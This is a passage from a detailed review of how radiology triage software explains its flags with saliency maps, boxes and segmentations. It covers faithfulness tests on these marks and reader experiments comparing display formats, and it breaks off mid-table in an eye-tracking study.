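A single network can also do both jobs, as in Yao and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier. It gives each cell of its location map a probability, then combines these probabilities into one score, a step called pooling.

The pooling rule affects both the score and the map. Suppose that a map has 4,096 cells, 40 of them lie over a nodule and have a value of 0.90, and the rest have a value of 0.01. Taking the maximum gives a score of 0.90. Taking the average gives 0.02, because the normal cells swamp the nodule. According to Yao and colleagues, maximum pooling also tends to produce maps that underestimate the size of abnormalities, and average pooling maps that overestimate it. They use a compromise called log-sum-exp:

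score = (1/r) × log(average of exp(r × cell value))

The result approaches the maximum as r grows and the average as r nears zero. With r = 10, the score in the example is 0.44. Yao and colleagues let the network learn r during training, subject to a lower limit.

In this design, the score is a fixed function of the map, so the map and the priority can't contradict each other, and a reviewer could check the calculation. But the map doesn't explain why a cell has a high value, because each cell's value depends on a large part of the image, which may include a chest drain.

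Some networks have shared early layers but separate final layers for the priority and the outline. This takes less computation than two separate networks, but the two outputs can still be inconsistent.

### Tissue map first, referral urgency second

The outline is part of the reason for a scan's priority when the software calculates the priority from it. De Fauw and colleagues built an early system of this kind with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected near-infrared light to make a three-dimensional image of the retina. It recommends how urgently a patient needs an appointment, so it orders referrals instead of a radiologist's worklist.

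The first network assigns each voxel to one of 15 classes, which include layers of the retina, types of fluid and scarring, and image artefacts. The second network receives only this tissue map, gives the probability of several diseases and recommends one of four referral levels: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. It was trained on 14,884 scans that the first network had segmented and clinicians had labelled with the diagnosis and the right referral level.

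In a test on 997 patients, the system chose the wrong level for 5.5%. The two best retina specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scans. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

De Fauw and colleagues also trained a classifier that made the recommendation directly from the scan, and it too had an error rate of 5.5%, so using the tissue map did not measurably reduce accuracy. In *iERM*, a later system that grades scar tissue on the surface of the retina, segmenting first gave higher accuracy than an ordinary classifier.

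The design also makes some failures visible. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The system used five copies of the segmentation network, and their maps of these scans differed so widely that anyone comparing them could see something was wrong. The researchers then retrained only the segmentation network, adding 152 partly outlined scans from the new machine but no new referral labels. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four of 116 patients.

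A viewer displays the recommendation with the disease probabilities, the volume of each tissue and maps of its thickness. The tissue map explains the recommendation more faithfully than a saliency map in one important respect, because nothing outside the tissue map can affect the recommendation. But the second step is still a neural network, and the viewer doesn't show how that network weighs a pocket of fluid against a scar. The study tested only the system's accuracy, not whether clinicians made better decisions with the maps.

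The system did less well outside the hospital. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*, tested it on patients of high-street optometrists. It could process the scans of only 204 of 396 participants. Among these, it detected 74% of the patients who needed an urgent referral (95% confidence interval 54% to 89%). It also recommended a referral for about 80% of the patients who didn't need one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that fixed rules in the software differ from clinicians' judgement. If so, clinicians need to see the rule that the software uses to assign a level of urgency, as well as a clear view of the tissue.

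### Haemorrhage volume as a priority

VIOLA-AI, a recent system that Liu and colleagues developed at Oslo University Hospital, bases its flag on segmentation. Two types of segmentation network process each head CT. If they find blood, the software sends the hospital's archive an image with the area outlined and its volume. If they find none, it sends a green circle. Over three months in 2024, staff sent the system scans from 2,167 patients, 154 of whom had a haemorrhage. Results took three minutes on average, compared with 35 minutes for the radiologist's report.

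The outline makes many false alarms easy to reject. The software mistook calcifications, a partly calcified tumour and motion artefacts for blood. A radiologist who sees an outline around a calcified structure knows at once what triggered the flag and why it is wrong.

During the study, radiologists corrected the outlines of 40 haemorrhages, and the researchers retrained the networks with the corrected outlines. Sensitivity rose from 83.1% to 90.3% on scans from the study period. This may overstate the benefit, because the 40 scans came from the same period and some may also have been in the test. On a separate set kept out of training, sensitivity rose only from 98.6% to 100%, and specificity fell from 94% to 90%.

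Liu and colleagues don't report using the volume to reorder the worklist, but software could sort cases by it and display "Suspected haemorrhage, 30 mL" as the reason. The calculation is simple. If each voxel measures 0.5 by 0.5 by 5 mm, its volume is 1.25 cubic millimetres, so 24,000 voxels of blood make 30 mL. In the United States, the outline, and probably the volume, would disqualify the product from the triage class.

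Volume alone would be a poor rule because, as Nawabi and colleagues note, haemorrhages under 15 mL in the thalamus, deep in the brain, predict worse outcomes than larger ones near the surface. A sensible formula would multiply the volume by a weight based on location, which the segmentation also provides. But the outlines may be least accurate where small haemorrhages are most dangerous. Nawabi and colleagues' network had a Dice score of only 0.70 in the brainstem, though the test set included nine brainstem cases.

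Errors in volume matter most near a cut-off. *Deep learning-based automated segmentation of intracerebral haemorrhage, intraventricular haemorrhage and perihaematomal oedema* compared a network's volumes with manual ones. The average difference was about half a millilitre, but 95% of differences should fall between −8.21 and 7.26 mL. A haemorrhage that the software measures at 28 mL could therefore be anywhere from about 20 to 36 mL. If the department's top priority level starts at 30 mL, the software may place this patient too low. Sorting by volume without levels would reduce the effect of such errors.

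A precise volume can also make a false haemorrhage flag more convincing, even though what it measures isn't a haemorrhage. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* covers Rapid ICH, a product whose volumes had a median error of 3 mL compared with experts' outlines. In another study of the product, at a single hospital, only 44.7% of its flags were correct.

### Choosing between the three marks

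| | Saliency map | Bounding box | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Case labels | A box around every abnormality | An outline of every abnormality, at least on some slices |
| Tie to the model's decision | Estimates how regions affected the score | Direct if the box's confidence sets the priority, none if a separate network draws it | Direct if the software calculates the priority from it, none if a separate network draws it |
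| Precision of outline | Often one coarse cell | Position and extent, but not shape | Can approach expert agreement for abnormalities with clear edges |
| Image area obscured | Up to the whole image | A thin border, mostly outside the abnormality | The whole abnormality if filled, or its edge if drawn as a line |
| Measurements offered | None that are reliable | Number of findings, rough height and width | Area, volume, thickness and location |
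| Diffuse disease | Can cover it, but the boundary depends on the cut-off | One large box with much normal tissue | Can follow it, but less accurately |
| No finding | May still show a bright spot | No box | No outline, volume of zero |

A segmentation is more precise than a bounding box, but it can hide the pixels that matter most. A solid segmentation of a 600-pixel crescent of air beside a collapsed lung covers the whole crescent. A box of 40 by 100 pixels around the same crescent, drawn with a one-pixel border, covers 276 pixels, few of them in the crescent. Drawing only the outline of the segmentation hides less, but the line covers the faint edge of the lung that a radiologist looks for when diagnosing a collapse. Software that shows segmentations should let the reader switch them off with a single key.

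Diffuse disease has no clear edge for an expert to draw or a network to learn. The swelling around a haemorrhage fades into normal brain, and Nawabi and colleagues' network had a Dice score of 0.71 for it. *Deep learning-based automated segmentation of intracerebral haemorrhage, intraventricular haemorrhage and perihaematomal oedema* reports 0.53, with volumes off by almost 14 mL on average. A box around fluid that has spread through both lungs would enclose most of the chest and give the radiologist no new information. Naming the finding and the affected side may be more useful in such cases.

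An image without a box or outline may mean that the software found nothing, found something just below its threshold, or failed to run. VIOLA-AI's green circle confirms that the analysis finished, but it looks the same for a clearly normal scan and for one with a suspicious region at a probability of 0.45. Green also suggests that nothing is wrong, but at a sensitivity of 90.3%, about 15 of the 154 patients with a haemorrhage would have had a green circle.

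## Testing whether an explanation matches the model and the lesion

Before radiologists rely on a mark, the developer should show that it falls on the lesion and reflects what the classifier used. Five tests cover this, and a hospital choosing a product can ask for all the results. The studies below all tested marks on single images, and none checked whether a mark explains a case's place in a worklist.

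### The five tests

| Test | Procedure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Compare the mark with experts' outlines or boxes | It matches them much better than a fixed map that is the same for every image | The fixed map does as well |
| Weight randomisation | Replace the classifier's trained weights with random numbers and compute the map again | The map changes completely | The map looks much the same |
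| Repeatability | Train the same network twice from different random starting points and compare the maps | The maps agree | The maps differ, although both networks are equally accurate |
| Reproducibility | Train two different network designs on the same images and compare the maps | The maps agree | The maps differ, although both networks are equally accurate |
| Deletion | Erase the highlighted region and run the classifier again | The score falls much further than after erasing random regions of the same size | The score falls by about the same amount |

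*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced the weight randomisation test. A network with random weights has learned nothing about collapsed lungs, so if its saliency map still resembles the trained network's, the pattern must come mainly from the image itself, such as the edges of the ribs.

The two retraining tests are harder to interpret. If one copy of a classifier relies on the air beside the lung and another relies on a chest drain, faithful maps of the two should differ. A failure may therefore reflect a difference between the classifiers rather than a flaw in the maps. Failures still matter to a hospital because manufacturers retrain their software, and the same X-ray could get a different map after an update.

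Deletion is the most direct test of faithfulness. For the earlier X-ray with a 0.60 probability of a collapsed lung, the tester divides the image into small patches and erases them from most to least highlighted, then repeats the process in random order.

| Share of the image erased | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most highlighted patches first | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Random order | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

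The area under each curve, divided by the curve's width, is 0.25 for the saliency map and 0.53 for the random order, so the map passes. A related test, insertion, starts from an empty image and restores the most highlighted patches first, so a larger area is better.

For triage software, the tester can also check whether the erasure reorders the worklist. With an urgency weight of 10, erasing the first 10% of this X-ray lowers its priority from 6.0 to 2.5. It would then rank below the X-ray with the probable nodule, which has a priority of 2.85.

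A hospital can run the localisation test itself, and often the deletion test too, which, like occlusion, needs only the product's scores. Only the manufacturer can randomise the weights or retrain the network. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* measures the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map when someone subtly alters the image. The study applied this measure to a commercial vendor's research prototype as well as its own models.

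Some developers offer much weaker evidence. For *LungCraft* (2026), a system for diagnosing lung cancer, two reviewers from the developers' institution looked at six Grad-CAM maps without a blinded protocol. The developers acknowledge that this was not a clinical validation. The reviewers also could not have detected an unfaithful map, because they only compared the highlights with the tumours.

### Eight saliency methods on chest X-rays

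In 2020, Arun and colleagues ran every test except deletion. They trained two common convolutional networks on two sets of X-rays, 10,675 for collapsed lung and 14,863 for pneumonia, then applied eight saliency methods.

They measured localisation with a precision-recall curve. At any cut-off, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the experts' mark, and recall is the share of the mark that the map highlights. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect map. For a random map, it is about the share of the image that the lesion covers. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no similarity.

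| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation, best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Localisation, worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Localisation, average of the experts' marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Localisation, trained network | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Methods that failed weight randomisation | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Repeatability, best and worst method | 0.643 and 0.176 | 0.836 and 0.270 |
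| Repeatability, trained network | 0.976 | 0.802 |
| Reproducibility, best and worst method | 0.487 and 0.169 | 0.754 and 0.184 |

A U-Net trained to outline collapsed lungs and a RetinaNet detector trained to draw boxes around pneumonia both performed significantly better than every saliency method.

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients and highlights whole regions instead of single pixels, was the best saliency method for localisation. But it failed weight randomisation on both sets of X-rays. To pass, the map from the randomised network had to differ from the original map at least as much as the maps of two different X-rays differ from each other. Grad-CAM passed on both sets, though it located collapsed lungs no better than the average of the experts' marks. A buyer who looked at only one of these tests could therefore choose a different method depending on the test.

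The pass mark for repeatability and reproducibility was set somewhat arbitrarily at 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. Grad-CAM scored below it on collapsed lungs and above it on pneumonia. The U-Net's 0.976 is probably too high, because two outlines of a small lesion are mostly blank and look alike even if they differ at the lesion. The Dice score between the two outlines would be a fairer comparison.

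### Good localisation from a map that ignores the model

The average of the experts' marks in the table is the same picture for every patient and contains no information about the classifier, so it can't be faithful. Yet only XRAI located either condition significantly better than this average did. Pneumonia tends to appear in certain parts of the lungs, so a map that always highlights those parts often overlaps it.

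Some saliency methods may also locate lesions simply because lesions often have edges and contrast. A method that responds to edges will highlight them whatever the classifier does. On the pneumonia X-rays, Arun and colleagues found that two methods that average over noisy copies of the image located pneumonia better when the network had random weights than when it had been trained on the task.

Arun and colleagues point out that much of a chest tube can lie outside the outlined area. A localisation test therefore also penalises a map that correctly shows a classifier relying on the tube, whereas a deletion test would not.

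### A human benchmark for ten findings

Because experts' outlines differ, Saporta and colleagues (2022) had a separate group of radiologists mark the same X-rays and used that group's accuracy as the benchmark. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the researchers tested seven saliency methods on ten findings, including lung lesions, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart, and that the heat maps consistently did worse than the radiologists.

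Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. It fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The coarse grid of a Grad-CAM map would explain much of this. Several of the urgent findings in a worklist are small or thin.

Grad-CAM also located findings better when the classifier was more confident. In triage, the map is therefore least reliable for cases that barely passed the threshold, where a radiologist most needs help. Developers should report localisation separately for these cases, instead of one average for all flagged cases.

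### How the erased area affects the deletion test

Both of these studies are several years old and used convolutional classifiers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* ran deletion and insertion tests in 2026 on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The researchers erased patches by filling them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or by removing them from the transformer's calculations (attention masking). The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

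| Order of erasing | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches (first column), Grad-CAM was barely better than random, although the same maps look faithful in the last column. The researchers think the fixed black and white values lowered the classifier's confidence wherever they appeared, because those values lay outside the range of the real scans and were unlike anything in its training data. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM intended to be more faithful, did slightly worse than random with black patches and clearly better with attention masking.

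A manufacturer could therefore make a saliency map look better or worse by choosing the fill. A buyer should ask which fill was used and how random erasing performed with it, and be wary of a result from a single fill. Even with attention masking, the ranking depended on how much of the image the researchers erased. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which resembles the attention method described earlier, tied over the whole curve, but rollout was ahead over the first 30%. That first part is arguably more relevant to a radiologist, who will look at the brightest regions.

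The study also compared the maps by eye. In a malignant example, all the methods that explain a single class highlighted the lesion, although their deletion scores differed widely across the test set. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the methods may rank differently on a more accurate model. But low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, because a faithful map should show what a classifier relies on even when the classifier is often wrong.

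### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Software can derive a heat map from the model's attention, or a user can ask the model to mark the finding. Three recent studies tested such models on chest X-rays.

*XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models that match images with text. The models located large, well-defined abnormalities reasonably well but were much worse on small or diffuse ones. Saporta and colleagues found much the same weakness in older convolutional classifiers. Models trained on chest X-rays did better than those trained on general images.

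*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) also tested faithfulness, mainly in original and fine-tuned versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google. On 637 X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, the original model's attention covered the correct boxes less (0.037) than boxes placed at random elsewhere (0.052).

They then covered each of 256 patches in turn and recorded how the answer changed. In a faithful map, the patches with the most attention would have the largest effect. The correlation between the two rankings, which can run from −1 to 1, was −0.098 for the original model and −0.168 for one fine-tuned version. On a second set of X-rays it was slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. All these values are close to zero, so the attention maps contained almost no information about which patches affected the answer most.

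A model called LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. It hardly used the image, so a map had little to explain, and the model's positive correlation of 0.137 should not count as a pass. Checking whether the answer changes when the image is missing takes little effort, and a developer should do it before testing any map.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed and no vision-language model did. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because their evidence against the attention maps is convincing but their evidence for the classifiers' maps is weak. The brightest point of one classifier's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline in 37.5% of cases, and 20.9% of the map's total intensity lay inside it. For the attention map of a fine-tuned MedGemma, the figures were 42.9% and 21.4%. In the insertion test, that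 classifier's advantage over random maps was statistically significant but tiny (0.690 against 0.666).

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tackled the problem that a radiologist's box may not show what the model used. They asked six models whether an X-ray showed a given finding, and kept a case only if it met three conditions:

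- The model answered correctly.
- The answer changed when an image-editing program removed the finding from the radiologists' box.
- The answer stayed the same when the program edited the rest of the image.

In the remaining cases, the model did depend on the region inside the box, so a map that misses the box is probably unfaithful to the model as well as badly placed. Only 2.3% of cases remained for one general-purpose model and 4.9% for a medical version of the same model, so the results describe an unusually clear minority of cases. The table gives the average IoU on three sets of X-rays for questions that the models answered directly.

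| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to mark the region | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Asking, then refining the mark with a segmentation network | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| MedFocus | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Asking the model to draw a box was the worst of these methods. Even when the model correctly answers "yes, there is fluid", the box is a separate output and need not match the region the answer was based on.

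Gradient-weighted attention highlighted regions so broad that they contained nearly every box in full. A mark that covers most of the chest is useless to a radiologist, yet the method's IoU was higher than Grad-CAM's on two of the three sets.

Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, finds named parts of the chest, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, blacks out each in turn, and reports the one whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's answer. This comes close to building the deletion test into the explanation, and the name of the region gives the radiologist something to check. But if the finding is a small nodule, naming a whole lung shows only roughly where it is.

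Xiong and colleagues designed both the benchmark and MedFocus, the method that performed best on it, so an independent comparison would be useful. Part of MedFocus's lead also comes from the choice of cut-off. When they tuned the cut-off for each method, the average IoU of integrated gradients doubled from 0.13 to 0.26, compared with 0.38 for MedFocus.

### Applying the tests to boxes and segmentations

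If software presents a detector's box as the reason for a flag, the box is an explanation and needs a faithfulness test. Developers rarely think of it that way, but they can adapt each of the five tests to boxes.

To test localisation, the tester should compare boxes with boxes and outlines with outlines, and should count missed lesions and false marks as well as measure overlap. For the two retraining tests, the tester can calculate the IoU between the marks produced by two separately trained networks.

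Weight randomisation tests whether a mark on the image, such as a box, comes from the same network as the priority. The tester randomises the weights of the network that sets the priority and runs the software again. If a separate network draws the box, the box stays where it was, so it fails as an explanation of the priority even if it fits the haemorrhage well. If the highest-scoring box sets the priority, the boxes become meaningless along with the score, and the explanation passes.

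To test deletion, the tester can apply Jaheen's check to the box. The tester fills the box with surrounding tissue in one copy of the scan, fills a region of the same size elsewhere in another copy, and compares the scores. Suppose the haemorrhage probability is 0.80 for the original scan, 0.30 with the box filled and 0.77 with the other region filled. The score then depended on something in the box. If filling the box leaves the score at 0.76, the software flagged the scan for another reason, and the radiologist should not treat the box as the reason for the flag. If a product returns only a flag, the tester can count how often the flag disappears.

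Sadanandan and Behzadan ran a similar test on CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, by covering the areas radiologists had boxed. On one set of X-rays, this affected the answer much more than covering a random region of the same size. On another set, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Passing the test on the manufacturer's images therefore doesn't guarantee passing it on a hospital's own, which is a reason to repeat the test after installation.

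When a segmentation feeds into the priority, the tester can edit the outline instead of the image. In software that sorts by haemorrhage volume, deleting half the outlined voxels should halve the volume and move the case down accordingly. This checks the link between the outline and the priority, but the tester still has to compare the outline with the scan.

### Radiologists' descriptions of occlusion maps

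A map can pass every technical test and still leave the radiologist unsure what it shows. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022), Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues showed 36 radiologists one slice from each of 20 lung cancer screening scans, together with an occlusion map. The radiologists, who knew the software's result, drew rectangles around the highlighted areas and described them as they would in a report.

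The radiologists gave 1,009 descriptions of 41 separate areas. They agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five areas (12%). Part of the disagreement may come from the format, because radiologists normally scroll through neighbouring slices to tell a vessel from a nodule. Even so, they evidently interpreted the same unlabelled coloured spots differently.

The software had misclassified five of the 20 cases. The researchers examined whether the descriptions gave reason to reject those outputs, and found that the answer differed between the two kinds of error.

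The software classified three benign cases as malignant. Radiologists used words that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated" and "spiculated" (with spiky edges), significantly more often for these cases than for benign cases it classified correctly. The map therefore gave them little reason to reject the false alarm and may have encouraged them to accept it. They also used "solid" and "circumscribed", which suggest a benign nodule, more often for these three cases than for real cancers. Gandomkar and colleagues see this as a partial basis for ruling out the error, but the support is weak because the study compared 14 terms and had only three such cases.

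In the other two cases, the software had classified a cancer as benign. The radiologists described these cancers much as they described the ones the software had detected, and used "irregular" and "spiculated" more often than for correctly classified benign cases. This is more encouraging, because it suggests that they could see the cancer despite the software's error.

However, the study had no group without maps, and nobody asked the radiologists to accept or reject an output, so it doesn't establish that the maps helped with either kind of error. False alarms matter more for triage because they are the errors that appear at the top of the list with a mark on them. Gandomkar and colleagues suggest matching highlighted areas to radiological terms, so that the reader would at least know what abnormality the software flagged.

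### Can an explanation justify a decision about one patient?

Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue that current explanation methods cannot justify individual decisions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) set out this objection and reply to it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. According to the objection, explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but a clinician with a single case often can't tell whether its explanation makes sense and has to rely on unsupported intuition.

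Cinà and colleagues concede much of this for images. If a map highlights a kidney, the clinician recognises a kidney but cannot tell whether the model also detected a kidney or responded to something else in the same place. They think explanations work better for health records, where an entry such as a glucose level has a clear meaning that a clinician can assess.

Their more general reply is that clinicians don't have to accept an explanation as proof. They already weigh conflicting test results, and they can check an explanation against what they know about the patient. In imaging, this means using the mark as a guide to where to look. A radiologist who looks at the boxed area and sees a haemorrhage has confirmed it from the scan, and the classifier's reasons no longer matter for that patient. For this purpose, localisation accuracy is the right test, and a box from a separate network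 is acceptable as long as the software doesn't present it as the reason for the flag.

This reply is sound when the radiologist finds something at the marked spot, but less so when the spot looks normal. In the earlier example with a prevalence of 2%, 18 of 116 flags were right. If the mark fell on the lesion in half of those 18 cases, a radiologist who checked only the marked spot would confirm nine flags and dismiss the other 107, nine of them wrongly. If it fell on the lesion in 90% of them, about two dismissals would be wrong. The mark can help confirm a flag, but the radiologist has to read the rest of the scan before rejecting one.

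Ghassemi prefers to use explanations for auditing. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she recommended them for monitoring systems and catching their flaws and biases. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* gives an example. Maps explaining correct COVID-19 predictions highlighted the lower lungs, but some also highlighted heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations on the X-ray. According to the study, this may mean the classifier relied on shortcuts. Erasing the wires and running the classifier again would show whether it relied on them.

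## Reader experiments that compare explanation formats

Reader studies can show whether a mark makes radiologists faster or more accurate, which technical tests don't. Six reader studies published from 2023 to 2026 compared explanation formats. All six presented one case at a time, outside any worklist.

A heat map can do better than an outline even if both are worse than no mark, so each experiment's comparison condition matters. Three of the six experiments tested readers without software. A fourth tested software that named a finding without explaining it, which is close to the bare flag that US rules allow.

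### Outlines, heat maps and both together

Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, changed only the way the software drew its findings. They took 249 chest X-rays of patients who had come to a South Korean emergency department with acute respiratory symptoms, and ran one commercial program on all of them. The program marks an area when its confidence in a finding is at least 15%. The readers saw these areas in three forms:

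- an outline without colour, with the confidence beside it as a number
- a heat map, red for high confidence and blue for low
- the outline, the number and the heat map together.

The colour in this heat map stood for the program's confidence in the finding, so it was not a saliency map.

Five trainee radiologists read every X-ray three times, at least a month apart, once with each of three displays in random order. A chest radiologist had used each patient's CT scan to decide which X-rays showed a significant abnormality, and 162 did.

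| | Outline | Heat map | Both | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 68.2% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Specificity | about 89% | about 89% | about 89% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Share of abnormalities detected | 63.9% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 81.4% |

Sensitivity was significantly higher with both marks than with the outline alone (p = 0.007). The difference of 3.3 points means that each reader detected about five more abnormal X-rays. Sensitivity with the heat map did not differ significantly from sensitivity with either of the other displays. A strict correction for the three comparisons between displays would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. The difference in sensitivity would still be significant, but the difference in accuracy between the outline and both marks (p = 0.037) would not.

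The gap between the readers and the software was much larger than the gap between displays. The software was right on roughly 137 of the 162 abnormal X-rays. The average reader was right on 110 with the outline and 116 with both marks, and therefore rejected at least 27 correct results with the outline and at least 21 with both marks. Some of this caution was useful, because the readers also rejected most of the software's false alarms.

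Hong and colleagues did not include a session without software, so their experiment doesn't show that any of the three displays helped. The five readers are among the study's authors and may have known what it was testing. The displays also differed in more than shape, since the outline gave the confidence as a number and the heat map as a colour.

### Adding a score and an overlay to text

A second experiment from the same year did include reading without software, and its most detailed display brought no improvement. In *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces on Lung Nodule and Mass*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) had ten radiologists at one Australian hospital, eight of them fully qualified, look for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays. They read without software and with three displays: text naming the finding, the text plus a confidence score, and both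 of these plus an overlay showing the location.

Sources disagree about how many of the X-rays showed nodules. Tang and colleagues state in their published abstract that 81 showed a nodule or mass and 59 were normal. The manufacturer's summary of Tang's conference poster (2023) lists 59 with nodules and 81 without. The abstract is the better source because it also explains how each group was confirmed, with tissue analysis for the 81 and CT for the 59.

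| Display | AUC | Difference from no software | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 0.82 | – | – |
| Text | 0.87 | +0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Text and score | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.46 |
| Text, score and overlay | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.66 |

The AUC here measures the radiologists' performance, not the software's. Text alone raised it by 0.05, and with text and a score it was 0.05 below the unaided level, but only the increase was statistically significant. The estimate for text with a score must therefore be much less certain, perhaps because the score affected some radiologists very differently from others, so that display may or may not have harmed their performance. The tests also compared each display with no software, so they don't establish that text alone is better than text with an overlay.

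Two features of the experiment may have put the fuller displays at a disadvantage. The radiologists had only 25 seconds per X-ray, so they had little time to read a finding, weigh a score and compare an overlay with the image underneath. The score and overlay also appeared only when the software had found something, so all three displays were just text on X-rays it considered normal. The fuller displays' worse results therefore probably came from the X-rays with a positive result, which are the ones that triage software would move up the list.

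### Boxes or comparison images

Software can draw a box to show a reader where to look, or it can show a typical example of the suspected disease beside the patient's image for comparison. In 2022 researchers randomly assigned 220 US physicians to one of these two formats. The physicians included 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine, and most of the 220 were still in training.

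Each physician read eight chest X-rays online. They looked at each X-ray alone first, then saw a diagnosis they believed came from an AI program, explained with either a box or a comparison image. The diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two, chosen at random for each physician. Radiologists had actually prepared the diagnoses and explanations to imitate a very good program. The experiment therefore tested each format close to its best, but it could not test faithfulness because no program had produced the diagnoses.

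| | Box | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct when the advice was right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Physician correct when the advice was wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, boxes had a statistically significant advantage of 7.5 points over comparison images. The largest gap was for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed with a box and 46% with a comparison image, probably because a picture of another patient's broken rib doesn't show which rib to examine. That case accounts for only part of the advantage, since without it the figures are 96.7% with boxes and 91.0% with comparison images.

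When the advice was wrong, comparison images did better by 2.5 points, but that difference could easily be chance. Each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, which makes this part of the experiment much weaker. If both differences are real, boxes gain 7.5 points on right advice and lose 2.5 on wrong advice, so they do better overall when more than a quarter of the advice is right. In the experiment, three quarters of it was. In the earlier triage example, only 15.5% of flags were right, and at that rate comparison images would do better by about a point.

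That calculation shouldn't decide a design, because most of the wrong advice in the experiment named the wrong disease on an abnormal X-ray, which is unlike a false flag. In only one of the eight cases, the X-ray was normal and the wrong advice was pneumonia. Eleven of 28 physicians correctly called it normal with a comparison image, and six of 28 with a box. When flags are unreliable, radiologists face this kind of error most often, but 56 readings are too few to settle which format is better for it.

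The researchers also devised a measure they call "simple trust" to investigate why boxes had this effect. It divides how closely the physician's final diagnosis agrees with the advice by the seconds spent considering the advice. If full agreement counts as 100%, a physician who fully agrees after 10 seconds scores 10% per second, and one who fully agrees after 25 seconds scores 4% per second. Quick rejection gives a large negative score, and a slow decision either way gives a score near zero.

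Physicians had higher simple trust in boxes than in comparison images, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret simple trust as reliance without verification. But speed is an imperfect sign of this, since looking inside a box takes less time than comparing two X-rays. A physician who agrees quickly with right advice may have checked it efficiently. The result for wrong advice is more worrying, because a physician who checked it properly should have rejected it.

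The advantage of boxes also depended on the reader's speciality and on the program's stated confidence, which was set at random between 65% and 94% for each piece of advice. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only if the stated confidence was below 80%, and the other physicians only if it was 80% or more. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence easily sway non-specialists, while radiologists are especially sceptical of comparison images shown with low confidence.

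The design makes this hard to confirm because the explanations changed along with the confidence score. High-confidence boxes fitted the abnormality more tightly, and low-confidence comparison images showed subtler examples of the disease. The physicians may have responded to the explanation, the score or both. The result is still a reason to test a mark in triage software together with the priority score that will appear beside it.

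### What boxes do to a radiologist's search

Eye tracking can show how a mark changes the way someone reads an image, which accuracy figures don't. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes marking suspected nodules or masses. The researchers placed the boxes to imitate software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so 96 of the 120 X-rays with a nodule or mass had a correct box, and 12 of the 60 normal X-rays had a false one.

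The main analysis covers only the X-rays with a correct box. The changes are averages, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Change with boxes |
|---|---|
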